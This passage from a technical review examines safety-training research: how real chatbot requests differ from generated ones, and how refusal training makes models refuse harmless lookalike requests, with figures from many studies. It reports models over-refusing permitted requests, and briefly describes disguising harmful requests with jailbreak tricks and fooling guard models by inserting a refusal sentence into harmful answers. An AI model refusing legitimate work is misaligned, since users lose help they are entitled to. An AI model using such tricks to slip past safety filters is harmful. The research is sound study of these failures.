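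In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched these logs for questions about digital security, where harmless and harmful requests often look alike. They started with 3.2 million conversations, dropped those flagged as toxic or not in English, and split the rest into single messages, of which 2.3 million were unique. Some messages ran to 700,000 characters. The researchers read the 200 longest and 500 random ones, found no security question over 7,000 characters, and removed everything longer. They also removed messages that opened with known jailbreak text (wording designed to get around a model's refusals). After both steps, 1.7 million messages remained.

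Two language models then judged whether each message concerned security or privacy, and a third broke ties. They selected 14,727 messages, less than 1% of those they judged. On a hand-labelled set of 500 messages, 98% of the ones they selected did concern security or privacy, and they found 86% of all the messages that did.

The researchers sorted the messages into nine topics and read 50 from each. A third were requests for general knowledge, such as what phishing is. Another 20.9% were requests for help with the user's own situation, often a blocked account, and 13.8% were requests for a text or tool on a security subject. Defensive questions made up 11.8% and questions about the chatbot itself 10.2%. Only 31 of the 450, or 6.9%, were harmful or offensive. The sample gave each topic equal weight, although online harassment had 336 messages in total and network security had 4,847, so the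 6.9% isn't an estimate for security questions in general.

Some of the harmful requests are as blunt as anything in AdvBench. One user asked for the "Best way to gather information about a contact without them knowing", and another wrote "I wanna make a botnet for educational purposes". Golchin and Wetter are writing about skilled attackers and may be right about them, but ordinary users apparently do announce bad intentions sometimes. Other requests in the group are mild, such as how to open a private browser window that an employer has disabled. Many policies would presumably allow answering that, so the researchers' "harmful" category doesn't match any particular policy.

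Stated purposes can be false, as in the botnet request, or mixed. One user wanted to hide a small computer holding passwords and cryptocurrency wallets in case the police raided the house, and asked whether a hard drive or a memory card would last longer and how to keep the device cool. The researchers' checklist for a good answer requires the model to refuse to help hide the device, but also to compare the storage options and recommend encryption. A training set that labels each request either "refuse" or "answer" has no correct label for this one.

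Kim and colleagues also tested how five models available in spring 2026 handled 270 requests for advice, 30 per topic. Each model answered every request ten times. Three language models scored the answers from 1 to 10 against checklists that the researchers had reviewed by hand.

| Model | Average score | Requests averaging at least 7 | Requests answered consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 8.67 | 98% | 97.0% |
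| Gemini 3.1 | 8.52 | 94% | 94.4% |
| Claude 4.7 | 8.47 | 91% | 92.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 7.90 | 77% | 89.6% |
| Llama 4 | 6.71 | 47% | 97.4% |

A needless refusal would fail most items on a checklist, so the three commercial models can't have refused harmless security questions very often. This is moderately good evidence against widespread false refusals on natural requests, at least for strong models and this subject. The test is less informative about missed violations, since few requests should have been refused.

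To measure consistency, the researchers had another model check whether the sentences that scorers quoted as evidence from one run supported those quoted from the next. Llama 4 was the most consistent model but also the worst. Good answers sometimes conflicted. When asked whether the padlock protocol HTTPS makes a website safe, Claude 4.7 said in one run that HTTPS guarantees two things and in another that it guarantees only encryption.

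The scorers also disagreed about what help was prohibited. For requests about getting around a ban or a school's website filter, Gemini 3.1 counted three of Llama 4's ten runs as giving help that the checklist ruled out. GPT 5.5 counted five and Claude 4.7 counted one. Some of the apparent inconsistency in the refusal boundary on natural requests may be uncertainty about what the policy allows.

### Length, directness and context

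Generated safety requests are usually shorter than chatbot messages. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) reports lengths for two safety datasets, and Zhao and colleagues report them for chat logs and for the instructions in Alpaca. Both papers measure length in tokens, which are words or parts of words, but they may split words differently.

| Requests | Writer | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, direct requests | Benchmark authors | 18 |
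| Alpaca | Language model | 20 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Users | 70 |
| WildJailbreak, disguised harmful requests | Language models | 142 |
| WildChat | Users | 296 |

Request lengths in WildChat have a standard deviation of 1,609, which suggests that a minority of users raise the average by pasting in whole documents. WildJailbreak's requests are long because language models rewrote short ones using two to seven tricks taken from real jailbreak attempts. So a developer can get long requests from a generator by asking for them.

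Some of the most direct comparisons come from research on simulated users, which are language models that play the user so developers can test a chatbot without recruiting people. Their messages can be longer or shorter than real ones. *AutoSim* (2026) reports that a model playing a search user wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. In *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), real WildChat users averaged 113 words per turn, while models prompted to imitate them averaged between 68 and 92. Real messages range from fragments to pasted documents, and generated ones tend to fall in the middle. In the customer service conversations of *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 29% of human turns were short, compared with only 1% of GPT-4o's.

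That paper also found that simulated customers volunteer a full name, an email address, an order number and a date all at once, while a real customer asks for help "with a return under Sarah". *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) comes closer to holding the content fixed, because it compares 998 real WildChat messages with a model's reconstruction of each. A language model rated how much the messages sounded like a user, and the real ones averaged 4.07 and the reconstructions 2.94. The largest gap was in how the writer paced the information. For refusals, this difference probably matters most. In the locked filing cabinet example, the real user never mentioned permission.

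Earlier messages in a conversation may not supply many of the missing facts. Kim and colleagues checked 171 security questions in their original conversations and found that only ten depended on what came before.

The tone of generated requests depends on the generator's instructions. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found words like "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of simulated turns and 19.9% of human ones, yet the commands in safety datasets are curt. In *TRACER* (2026), a lack of typos, fillers and unfinished sentences was one of the main signs that a user was simulated. *Lost in Simulation* narrowed some gaps by telling the simulator to be less polite, but *AutoSim* reports that prompting alone could not close the gap in behaviour and that changing the model's weights could. Pipelines like the one behind DiagSafe, which only instruct the generator to write what users would ask, may therefore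 produce less realistic requests than their developers hope.

None of these studies counts borderline requests, so their share of natural traffic is unknown. The nearest figure is from *The Safety Operator*, where models refused the harmless half of the pairs about 18–20% of the time, but those requests were designed to be difficult.

### Whose requests are in the logs

WildChat's users don't represent the general public. Its page was on Hugging Face, a site for people who work with AI models, and users shared the link on Reddit. Zhao and colleagues suspect that anonymity attracted people with something to hide. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, about twice its rate for LMSYS-Chat-1M, and classified 88.5% of the flagged messages as sexual. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that some users may have come from countries where ChatGPT is banned. WildChat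 also has a larger share of heavy users than a random sample of Bing Copilot users, although *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that nearly 95% of WildChat's users had only one conversation. Neither finding is very exact, because researchers identify users by internet address.

LMSYS-Chat-1M has a different bias. Its users came to compare models, so their messages are shorter and include more edge cases, according to *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025). *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends treating WildChat as a sample from one public service rather than a full record of ChatGPT use. This limitation had a practical effect in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), where WildChat predicted model behaviour less accurately than recent production traffic did.

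Real user logs also contain templates. Zhao and colleagues found one jailbreak text, copied from the internet, 3,903 times in messages from only 211 users. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) discarded everything from September 2024 onwards in the larger WildChat-4.8M release because of huge spikes in activity that didn't look like conversation. An audit that treated repetition as a sign of generated text would therefore misjudge some of what users send.

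Harmful requests raise a more serious problem. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) notes that the public version of WildChat-4.8M contains only conversations that were not flagged as toxic, and Kim and colleagues also excluded flagged conversations. A toxicity filter is most likely to catch openly worded violations, which is part of why the remaining harmful requests will tend to look indirect and polite. Comparing them with AdvBench would exaggerate how subtle real users are.

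### From a difference in the data to a model's mistakes

As with the inference datasets, someone has to run a model to show that it relies on a clue found in the data.

An early test used ToxicChat, a set of first messages from conversations with Vicuna during two weeks of spring 2023. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) labelled the messages with help from an automatic filter, then tested existing filters on them. They also trained a small language model, RoBERTa-base, on six older datasets combined and, separately, on half of ToxicChat.

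| Filter | Share of flagged messages that were toxic | Share of toxic messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 90.9% | 2.7% |
| OpenAI moderation | 84.3% | 11.7% |
| HateBERT | 6.3% | 77.3% |
| RoBERTa, six older datasets | 50.2% | 37.2% |
| RoBERTa, ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% |

Perspective and OpenAI's filter missed nearly all the violations, while HateBERT caught most of them but flagged about 15 harmless messages for each violation it caught. These filters are long out of date. The comparison between the two RoBERTa models is more useful, because only their training data differs. Of the older datasets used alone, ConvAbuse gave the best overall results. It consists of abusive conversations with earlier chatbots, so it is the closest match to this setting. The model trained on ToxiGen, a machine-generated set of statements about minority groups, caught 61.3% of the toxic messages,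 but four in five of the messages it flagged were harmless.

ToxicChat shows that filters trained on other kinds of text can do badly on chatbot requests. It is weak evidence about templates specifically, because much of the older data came from social media, where people post opinions instead of making requests. Definitions of toxicity also differ between the datasets. The model trained on ToxicChat had an advantage too, because its test messages came from the same two weeks as its training messages and may have included the same copied jailbreaks.

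*Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) reports that moderation models do well on synthetic hate speech and much worse on real tweets, and suggests that they are overfitted to the predictable grammar of generated text. Another possible explanation is that the tweets are harder, since many require background knowledge that the synthetic examples state explicitly.

Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, trained a classifier using only which words a request contains, much like the partial-input tests on inference data. It ranked a malicious request above a harmless one 99% of the time when both came from the datasets it was trained on. Most of the malicious and harmless requests came from separate datasets, so the classifier may have partly learned to tell the datasets apart. On unseen datasets, including ToxicChat, the share of malicious requests it detected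 fell from 62% to 40%. It still ranked the malicious request higher 95% of the time, so the words did carry information about harm, and part of the drop came from a cut-off that no longer suited the data.

The audits of safety data also tested models. Golchin and Wetter found that models refused far fewer harmful requests once the overt wording was removed. They infer that developers' private training data probably contains similar cues, which is reasonable but indirect, since AdvBench and HarmBench are test sets. Feng and colleagues inserted a refusal sentence into otherwise unchanged harmful answers. Guards trained on WildGuardMix or GR-Train often switched their verdict to harmless, but much less often when the inserted sentence was neutral. For guards trained on Aegis2 data, the two kinds of sentence had nearly the same effect.

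The missing combination would explain this pattern. But the guards also differ in their underlying models and in the rest of their training, and some guards with undisclosed training data showed the same weakness. To show that the missing combination is the cause, someone would have to train the same model twice, on data that differs only in whether it includes the combination.

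## Training experiments: how refusing spreads to harmless requests

In a typical training experiment, researchers teach a model to refuse a set of harmful requests and count how many harmless requests it refuses before and after the training. They can then change one part of the training data and repeat the experiment. Many of the test requests are lookalikes, harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in wording or topic.

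### Ruling out the effect of extra training

Any further training might make a model more cautious, whatever the data. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, checked for this with a control. They took harmful requests disguised with role play and similar tricks, kept those that the model answered only some of the time, and trained it on one of its own safe responses to each. The control model trained on the same number of ordinary harmless requests. In a further version, the harmful requests alternated with harmless ones written in the same jailbreak style. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with ranges where there were two test sets or two ways of choosing the harmful requests:

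| Training data | Ordinary harmless requests refused | Jailbreak-style harmless requests refused | Disguised harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.5% | 20–22% | 11.5% |
| Ordinary harmless requests | 4.7% | 28–32% | 12.8% |
| Harmful requests | 32–36% | 74–84% | 2–3% |
| Harmful and jailbreak-style harmless requests | 14–17% | 30–51% | 5–8% |

The control hardly changed on ordinary requests, so the harmful examples must have caused the rise in refusals. The jailbreak-style harmless requests reversed much of that rise but increased missed violations by three to five percentage points. A smaller Llama model showed the same pattern with larger increases.

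Some of the false refusals fit the worked example of the frame, because jailbreak style marked the harmful examples and the model began to refuse harmless requests in that style. But refusals of ordinary requests, which don't have that style, rose at least sevenfold, so the model had apparently also become more likely to refuse in general. An experiment on refusal triggers has to separate these two effects.

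### What remains when the harm is removed

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, looked at the harmless parts of harmful training requests. They worked mainly with an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which answers most harmful requests, so nearly all the refusing they measured came from their own training. That training minimises

α × (loss on refusing harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on answering harmless requests).

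The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1, the model learns only from refusals. At α = 0.2, the harmless examples get four times the weight of the harmful ones.

To isolate the possible triggers, the researchers gave GPT-4o each harmful training request with worked examples. GPT-4o listed the harmless events in the request, then rewrote it, changing only what was needed to remove the harm. The researchers sent the result back to GPT-4o as an ordinary request and repeated the extraction if GPT-4o declined to answer. In one example, a request about breaking into a locked filing cabinet to steal documents becomes a question about how to open an office cabinet and take documents out "legally and securely".

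GPT-4o then reworded these harmless remainders at three levels. Level 1 keeps every entity, event and action but may use different words. Level 2 may drop one of them, and level 3 may drop any number. The filing cabinet disappears at level 3, which asks only how to "safely obtain documents from an office environment". The uncensored Llama 3 refused these shares of the requests:

| Test requests | Before training | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
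|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless remainders | 3.6% | 71.4% | 100% |
| Level 1 | 3.2% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Level 2 | 3.2% | 64.3% | 99.6% |
| Level 3 | 2.0% | 45.4% | 96.4% |

At α = 1, the model trains only on refusals and ends up refusing almost everything, so those results reveal little about what triggers a refusal. At α = 0.2, refusals fell by less than one point at Level 1, which changes the words but keeps the content, and fell substantially only once the content began to disappear. This suggests that the model learned to associate refusing more with the subject matter of the harmful examples than with their exact phrasing. GPT-4o's paraphrases are still tidy instructions, though, so the test can't show how the model would respond to a harmless request full of typos.

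The table also omits refusal rates for harmless requests on unrelated subjects. If the α = 0.2 model refused 45% of those requests, most of its refusals would come from a general tendency to refuse, and only about 26 percentage points from the triggers.

Xue and colleagues also looked for the triggers in the model's activations. In a Llama 2 model trained at α = 1, they compared activations for the remainders with those for ordinary requests from the Koala dataset. For each pair of a remainder and a Koala request, they calculated the cosine similarity at the last token in every layer from the fifteenth onwards, then averaged across those layers. They scored each Koala request by its average similarity to the 5, 10, 15 or 20 closest remainders. The Koala requests that the model refused scored higher than those it answered.

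This is fairly weak evidence. The model refused about 95% of the remainders, and it begins its answer from the activations at the last token. Two requests may therefore have similar activations there simply because the model is about to refuse both. Measuring the similarity before refusal training, then checking whether it predicts later refusals, would avoid this problem.

### Matched and generic harmless examples

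If harmless content in the harmful examples causes false refusals, a developer could show the model the same content with a helpful answer attached. Xue and colleagues did this with 248 of the remainders. For comparison, they used about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, the usual choice for the harmless part of such training. The uncensored Llama 3 gave these results:

| Test | Before training | With Alpaca | With matched examples |
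|---|---|---|---|
| Koala requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| JailbreakBench harmless requests refused | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| OR-Bench hard lookalikes refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| SORRY-Bench harmful requests answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| HEx-PHI harmful requests answered | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

Training on the matched examples gave far better results on harmless requests with about a ninetieth of the data, but the model also answered a few more requests it should have refused. That increase was larger when the researchers trained the same model by reinforcement learning. It then answered 25.3% of SORRY-Bench requests with matched examples, compared with 8.2% with Alpaca.

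In the results above, refusals are higher than before training on every harmless test set, although Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below that level. In their other three set-ups, the claim holds for two of 15 comparisons. Matched examples reduced the damage from refusal training but didn't remove it, and the model still refused more than half of the lookalikes in OR-Bench.

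Triggers also don't easily explain the maths result. School maths has nothing in common with burglary, yet the model trained with Alpaca refused maths problems more often than the α = 0.2 model refused the remainders. Perhaps the model learned to tell its two sources of training data apart. The rule "answer anything that looks like Alpaca and refuse the rest" fits the data as well as the policy does, and a maths problem may not look much like Alpaca. The rule would not fit training data that included matched examples, because they come from the same source as the harmful ones. Refusal rates on unseen Alpaca requests would help test this explanation. With reinforcement learning, the Alpaca version refused no maths problems but still refused 98% of the OR-Bench lookalikes, so the failure on maths depends on the training method.

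Another comparison does support the idea that close matching matters. When Xue and colleagues trained on the level 2 rewordings instead of the original remainders, refusals of Koala requests rose from 21% to 55%, almost as high as with Alpaca. At level 3 they reached 60%. Missed violations on SORRY-Bench fell by about half. The jump at level 2 is surprisingly large, since dropping one detail had lowered refusals only from 71% to 64% in the earlier test. There is only one figure for each condition, so chance is hard to rule out.

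Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) scored one set of responses both by keyword and with two GPT models as judges. For a model with ordinary refusal training, the two methods differed by at most nine points on five sets of lookalikes, so a 36-point gap on Koala is unlikely to come from the counting method. Keyword searches are less reliable for counting harmful requests that a model failed to refuse, because they also count responses that avoid the harmful part of a request without apologising.

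A more serious limitation is that all three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 or 2024. The remainders are also machine-written, and a model could learn a new shortcut from them by treating any request with an assurance like "legally and securely" as harmless.

### Why an update on one request moves another

A model uses the same parameters for every request. A training step that makes it likelier to refuse one request therefore changes its answers to others. Lu and colleagues use this to explain why false refusals rise together with correct ones. When training on request x with target answer y, the effect on another request x′ is approximately

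change in log-probabilities for x′ ≈ −η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y).

Here η is the size of the training step. G(x, y) depends on the gap between the model's current prediction and the target answer, so it determines which outputs the step pushes up or down. The similarity kernel K(x′, x) determines how much of that push carries over from x to x′. It is calculated by multiplying together two sets of sensitivities, which measure how each output for x and for x′ would change if each parameter changed slightly. K is large when the outputs for both requests depend on the same parameters in the same way. A(x′) converts changes in the model's raw scores into changes in log-probability. Lu and colleagues apply the formula only to the first token of the answer, which largely determines whether a refusal follows.

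A model with two parameters, a and b, shows how this works. Suppose a request's refusal score is the sum of a, which counts only if the request uses the frame from the worked example, and b, which counts only if the request is harmful. Both parameters start at zero. Training the model to refuse one harmful request in the frame raises each by 0.1. Training it to answer one harmless request in the frame then lowers a back to zero and leaves b at 0.1.

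| Request | Score after the refusal example | Score after the harmless example too |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, in the frame | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Harmful, not in the frame | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Harmless, in the frame | 0.1 | 0 |
| Harmless, not in the frame | 0 | 0 |

The step that spreads refusal to a harmless request in the frame also spreads it to a harmful request outside the frame, as the developer wants. Training on the matched harmless example removes the false refusal, but it also lowers the score of the harmful request in the frame, much as matched data increased missed violations in the experiments. Training on harmless requests outside the frame, even 22,000 of them, would leave the false refusal in place, because their kernel with the other kinds of request is zero.

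A real model also has parameters that affect nearly every request, which would explain a general rise in refusals. When Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals, the model's probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10% partway through.

To measure the kernel in real models, they took 25 harmful requests and 25 harmless lookalikes from XSTest, plus 25 ordinary requests from Alpaca. The full calculation is too large, so they approximated it with a few likely tokens and a subset of the parameters. The kernel between harmful requests and lookalikes was high at the start and stayed about the same throughout refusal training. A pretrained model may already have a concept of harm, but in these models it didn't keep the two kinds of request far enough apart to stop refusals from spreading.

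Lu and colleagues therefore added a stage before the usual refusal training. They adjusted the model's activations at a middle layer on 500 harmful requests and 250 lookalikes, so that requests of each kind moved closer together and away from the other kind. The model learned no refusals at this stage, but the kernel between harmful requests and lookalikes was much lower afterwards.

On OR-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B answered 34% of the lookalikes after refusal training alone and 71% with the extra stage. Llama-3-8B went from 59% to 85%. The share of safe responses to harmful requests fell by only one or two points. Llama-3-8B lost some general ability; for example, its score on a set of science questions fell from 45% to 39%. The gains on XSTest were also large, but they are weaker evidence because the extra stage trained the models on the same XSTest lookalikes.

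A developer could instead put the lookalikes straight into the refusal training with helpful answers. Lu and colleagues tried this, and OR-Bench compliance reached only 53% for Qwen2.5-7B and stayed at 59% for Llama-3-8B. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, using three older chat models and 500 training examples. The simpler method did better in eight of their 15 comparisons. On XSTest, for example, Llama-2-13B answered 90% of lookalikes with the simpler method and 84% with the extra stage. Chen and colleagues were testing a rival method of their own, so their trial isn't neutral, but their results leave the advantage of the extra stage unsettled.

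Lu and colleagues' proof that separating the activations must reduce the kernel also has a gap. One step replaces a quantity with a smaller one where an upper bound requires a larger one, so the proof isn't valid as written. Their measurements of the kernel before and after the extra stage are better evidence for the claim.

Chen and colleagues add the training answers to the account. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, they found that the gradients from different harmful examples, meaning the directions in which each one pushes the parameters, were very similar to each other. They attribute this to how repetitive refusals are. For a lookalike, let g_refuse be the gradient for refusing it and g_help the gradient for answering it. A step on the harmful examples, whose average gradient is g_harm, changes the model's preference for refusing the lookalike by about

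η × (g_refuse − g_help) · g_harm.

Training on harmful requests increases the model's preference for refusing a harmless lookalike when the harmful gradient lines up better with refusing the lookalike than with answering it. Chen and colleagues observed this alignment. The many harmful gradients are nearly identical and add up, while the gradients from lookalikes with helpful answers point in more varied directions. Correct labels on the lookalikes may therefore not be enough to cancel the effect.

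### Changing the refusal and keeping the request

If repetitive answers are part of the cause, changing the answers should change how often a model falsely refuses, even if the requests stay the same. Kim and Kim (2026) tested this in *Refuse without Refusal* on four base models, which have no chat training. They trained each model on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 harmful requests. Most safety answers in the original dataset open with a refusal sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that", followed by a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim used a larger model to separate the two parts, then trained on different combinations of them.

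They also tried two changes to the opening. In one, they replaced the refusal sentence with "Thank you for asking!" In the other, they used 15 differently worded refusal sentences. These are the shares of safe XSTest requests that the models refused:

| Answers to harmful requests in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence and rationale | 61% | 51% | 56% | 63% |
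| Refusal sentence only | 52% | 44% | 50% | 69% |
| Varied refusal sentences and rationale | 45% | 37% | 56% | 57% |
| "Thank you for asking!" and rationale | 56% | 45% | 49% | 46% |
| Rationale only | 29% | 25% | 32% | 35% |

Removing the refusal sentence cut false refusals by 24 to 32 points. The models still declined harmful requests, usually by explaining the danger instead of giving instructions. They answered at most 4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 6% in MaliciousInstruct, a similar test set. The length of the answers doesn't explain the difference. Llama-3.1-8B refused 26% of the safe requests when the rationale was cut to one sentence, about as long as a refusal sentence.

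The most informative result comes from the neutral opening "Thank you for asking!" The phrase doesn't refuse anything, yet models trained with it refused far more harmless requests than those trained on the rationale alone. However, only the answers to harmful requests began with the phrase, so it marked them as a group just as an apology would, and the model had to decide at the first word whether a request belonged to that group. The experiment shows that a fixed opening causes false refusals when it is reserved for harmful requests. To test whether fixed openings cause them in general, Kim and Kim would have needed to add the same phrase to the Alpaca answers.

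Lu and colleagues' formula suggests why the opening matters. Every row of the table uses the same requests, so the kernel is the same at the start of training, but G, the push from the target answer, differs. With a fixed opening, all 256 harmful examples make the same first word more likely, while with rationales alone they raise the probability of many different first words. The opening can also have a large effect without any refusal training. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), changing only the punctuation and spacing around the opening word "Okay" moved a base model's rate of harmful responses to unsafe requests between 0.2% and 42.4%.

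But training updates can't be the whole explanation. Kim and Kim also put a few example exchanges in Llama-3.1-8B's prompt without changing its parameters. The model refused 48% of the safe XSTest requests when the examples of declined requests included a refusal sentence and a rationale, compared with 19% when they included only the rationale.

Varying the refusal sentence helped three of the four models, though less than removing it did, and had no effect on Gemma-2-9B on XSTest. It also led Mistral-7B to answer 10% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, compared with 1% with the fixed sentence. A model may treat differently worded refusals as one kind of opening. Similarly, Feng and colleagues found that several refusal phrasings could each change a guard model's verdict to harmless.

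False refusals fell further when the rationale named the requested action, as in "counterfeiting money is illegal" instead of "this kind of behaviour is illegal". With specific rationales, Llama-3.1-8B refused 20% of the safe requests, down from 34% with generic ones. It also answered slightly more of the harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct, 5% compared with 2%.

### From the refusal sentence to single words

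Kim and Kim tested which words the models relied on by blanking out one word of a request at a time and measuring how much the model's uncertainty about the first word of its reply changed. They inspected the results for 79 harmless XSTest requests. In the Llama model trained with refusal sentences, the most influential word was a risky-sounding one in 48 cases and one that conveyed the meaning of the request in seven. In the model trained on rationales alone, the most influential word conveyed the meaning of the request in 78 cases.

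They then tried to create such an association deliberately by adding the refusal sentence only to training answers to requests containing a chosen word, such as "shoot". This affected about 51 of the 256 answers. When the chosen word was "shoot", Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of harmless requests containing it rose from 12% to 28%. When another word was chosen, the rate stayed between 10% and 12%. The effect of "money" was less specific. Refusals of harmless requests about money rose from 40% to 64% when "money" was the chosen word, but also to 58% when it was any of the others. With 50 test requests per word, that six-point difference is three requests.

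These results are stronger evidence than Xue and colleagues' that models learn particular words, because the training requests stay the same and only the answers to some of them change. The two findings are compatible, since a model could react both to the word "shoot" in a question about photography and to the general subject of office burglary, depending on what its harmful examples have in common.

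Larger models had the same problem. After training with the refusal sentence and rationale, Llama-3.1-70B refused 50% of the safe XSTest requests and Qwen2.5-72B refused 58%. After training on the rationale alone, they refused 25% and 21%, respectively. With the refusal sentence included, Qwen2.5-72B's rate was only five percentage points lower than Qwen2.5-7B's. The improvement should be larger if training on templates merely teaches a model to apply a concept it learned in pretraining, since a better pretrained model would then make fewer of these errors.

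When Kim and Kim trained Llama-3.1-8B on refusal sentences alone, its false refusal rate rose from 52% to 84% as they increased the number of harmful examples from 256 to 2,048. When they trained it on rationales alone, the rate stayed at about 30%. The number of Alpaca examples apparently stayed the same, so the larger sets also contained a higher proportion of harmful requests.

The false refusal rates are probably overestimates, because Kim and Kim's automatic judge counted any answer containing a disclaimer as a refusal, even if the answer went on to help. In one of their examples, the model apologises for being unable to kick a football and then gives tips on scoring a goal. A model trained on apologies will produce more answers like that, which may exaggerate the gap between the training conditions. The judge's labels matched those of human reviewers well, but the reviewers used the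 same strict definition and checked only the model trained on rationales.

Released chat models also refuse fewer safe requests than most of these experimental ones. By the same strict measure, Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 15% of the safe XSTest requests, and Mistral's chat model refused 4%. But the Mistral model also failed to refuse most harmful requests, answering 69% of those in AdvBench.

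## Training experiments: sentence patterns, varied data and real data

Researchers can test whether models learn sentence patterns instead of subjects by pairing each subject with one pattern in training, then swapping the patterns in testing. They can also remove one source of training requests at a time, such as generated text or real users' messages, and see which test scores fall.

### A sentence pattern for each kind of fact

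In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment about facts, not refusals. They gave each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, its own sentence pattern, meaning a sequence of parts of speech. They took pairs such as Paris and France from a knowledge base derived from Wikipedia and kept the wording neutral, as in "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France".

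The researchers trained three sizes of the open model OLMo 2 on 21,606 such examples, covering 17 kinds of fact, and tested them under five conditions. Each cell below gives the accuracy when the pattern matched the kind of fact, as in training, followed by the accuracy when the pattern belonged to another kind.

| Test sentence | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training wording | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
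| Synonyms, same pattern | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonyms, same pattern | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Random words, same pattern | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Paraphrase, different pattern | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

Using another fact's pattern roughly halved accuracy. Replacing words with their antonyms made almost no difference, but accuracy collapsed when the pattern contained random words. Larger models did much better on paraphrases but no better on patterns from another kind of fact.

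The neutral wording makes the result look worse than it is. A person has a birthplace, an occupation and a native language, and a sentence about "a fundamental association" could refer to any of them. The sentence pattern was often the only clue to which fact was meant, so a model had to use it to fit the training data. In real requests, people usually say what they want. The experiment shows that models readily learn to use sentence patterns as signals, but it doesn't show how much they rely on those patterns when the words carry the same information.

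Shaib and colleagues also tested released models on classifying the sentiment of tweets. When they used synonyms, the accuracy of OLMo 2 7B fell from 0.85 with familiar patterns to 0.48 with unfamiliar ones, and GPT-4o's fell from 0.69 to 0.36. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 with both. But the researchers counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with it and as unfamiliar otherwise, so any model that is sensitive to phrasing would tend to show a gap, whatever the cause.

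Shaib and colleagues take one of their examples from real refusal data. The WildJailbreak part of a public training set pairs the question "Can you guide me on how to bomb an interview?" with a refusal, although "bomb" here means to do badly. The grammatical pattern of the question's opening occurs 87 times in that part of the data, so a model could associate refusal with the word, the pattern or both. They also found that released models' refusals depended partly on the sentence frame around a request.

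### Removing one source at a time

An ablation removes one part of the training data and retrains the model without it. Guard developers usually report the results as F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged requests that are violations) with recall (the share of violations that the guard flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A perfect guard scores 100%. A drop can come from more false refusals, more missed violations or both, so these ablations give little evidence of which error changed.

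Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, built a guard for financial, medical and legal requests. To generate harmful requests, they gave GPT-4o a technical term and its Wikipedia summary. One example asks how to obscure high "haircuts", which in finance are reductions applied to an asset's value to allow for risk. The training set has 19,907 of these specialist examples, 8,859 from real users and 27,887 from human-written safety datasets. These are the F1 scores for classifying requests:

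| Training data | Average of six public test sets | ExpGuard's own test set |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 85.7 | 93.3 |
| Without generated specialist data | 85.1 | 85.3 |
| Without real users' requests | 84.1 | 93.2 |
| Without human-written data | 81.3 | 93.4 |

Removing the human-written data lowered scores on the public test sets by 4.4 points. A developer who looked only at the guard's own test set, which comes from the same pipeline as the specialist examples, would conclude that either source of human text could be removed.

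Removing the human-written examples caused a larger total loss than removing those from real users, but there were three times as many of them. For every 10,000 examples removed, the loss was about 1.6 points for human-written examples and 1.8 for those from real users, so the larger total doesn't show that human-written examples are more valuable. Some of their benefit may also come from familiarity with a dataset, since Aegis 2.0 supplied both human-written training examples and one of the public test sets.

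The eight-point gain from the specialist data on ExpGuard's own test is also hard to interpret. The harmful requests started from technical terms, while the harmless ones came from turning Wikipedia articles into questions and answers. A guard could gain some of those points by recognising how a request was produced.

*SingGuard-NSFA* similarly reports that training on different parts of its data changed scores on its developers' own benchmarks by only one or two points. Tests from the same pipeline as the training data are a poor way to decide which data sources a guard needs.

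An older ablation gives clearer evidence about natural requests. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a guard model on 86,759 examples. About 87% were generated, and only 1,888 (2%) came from real users.

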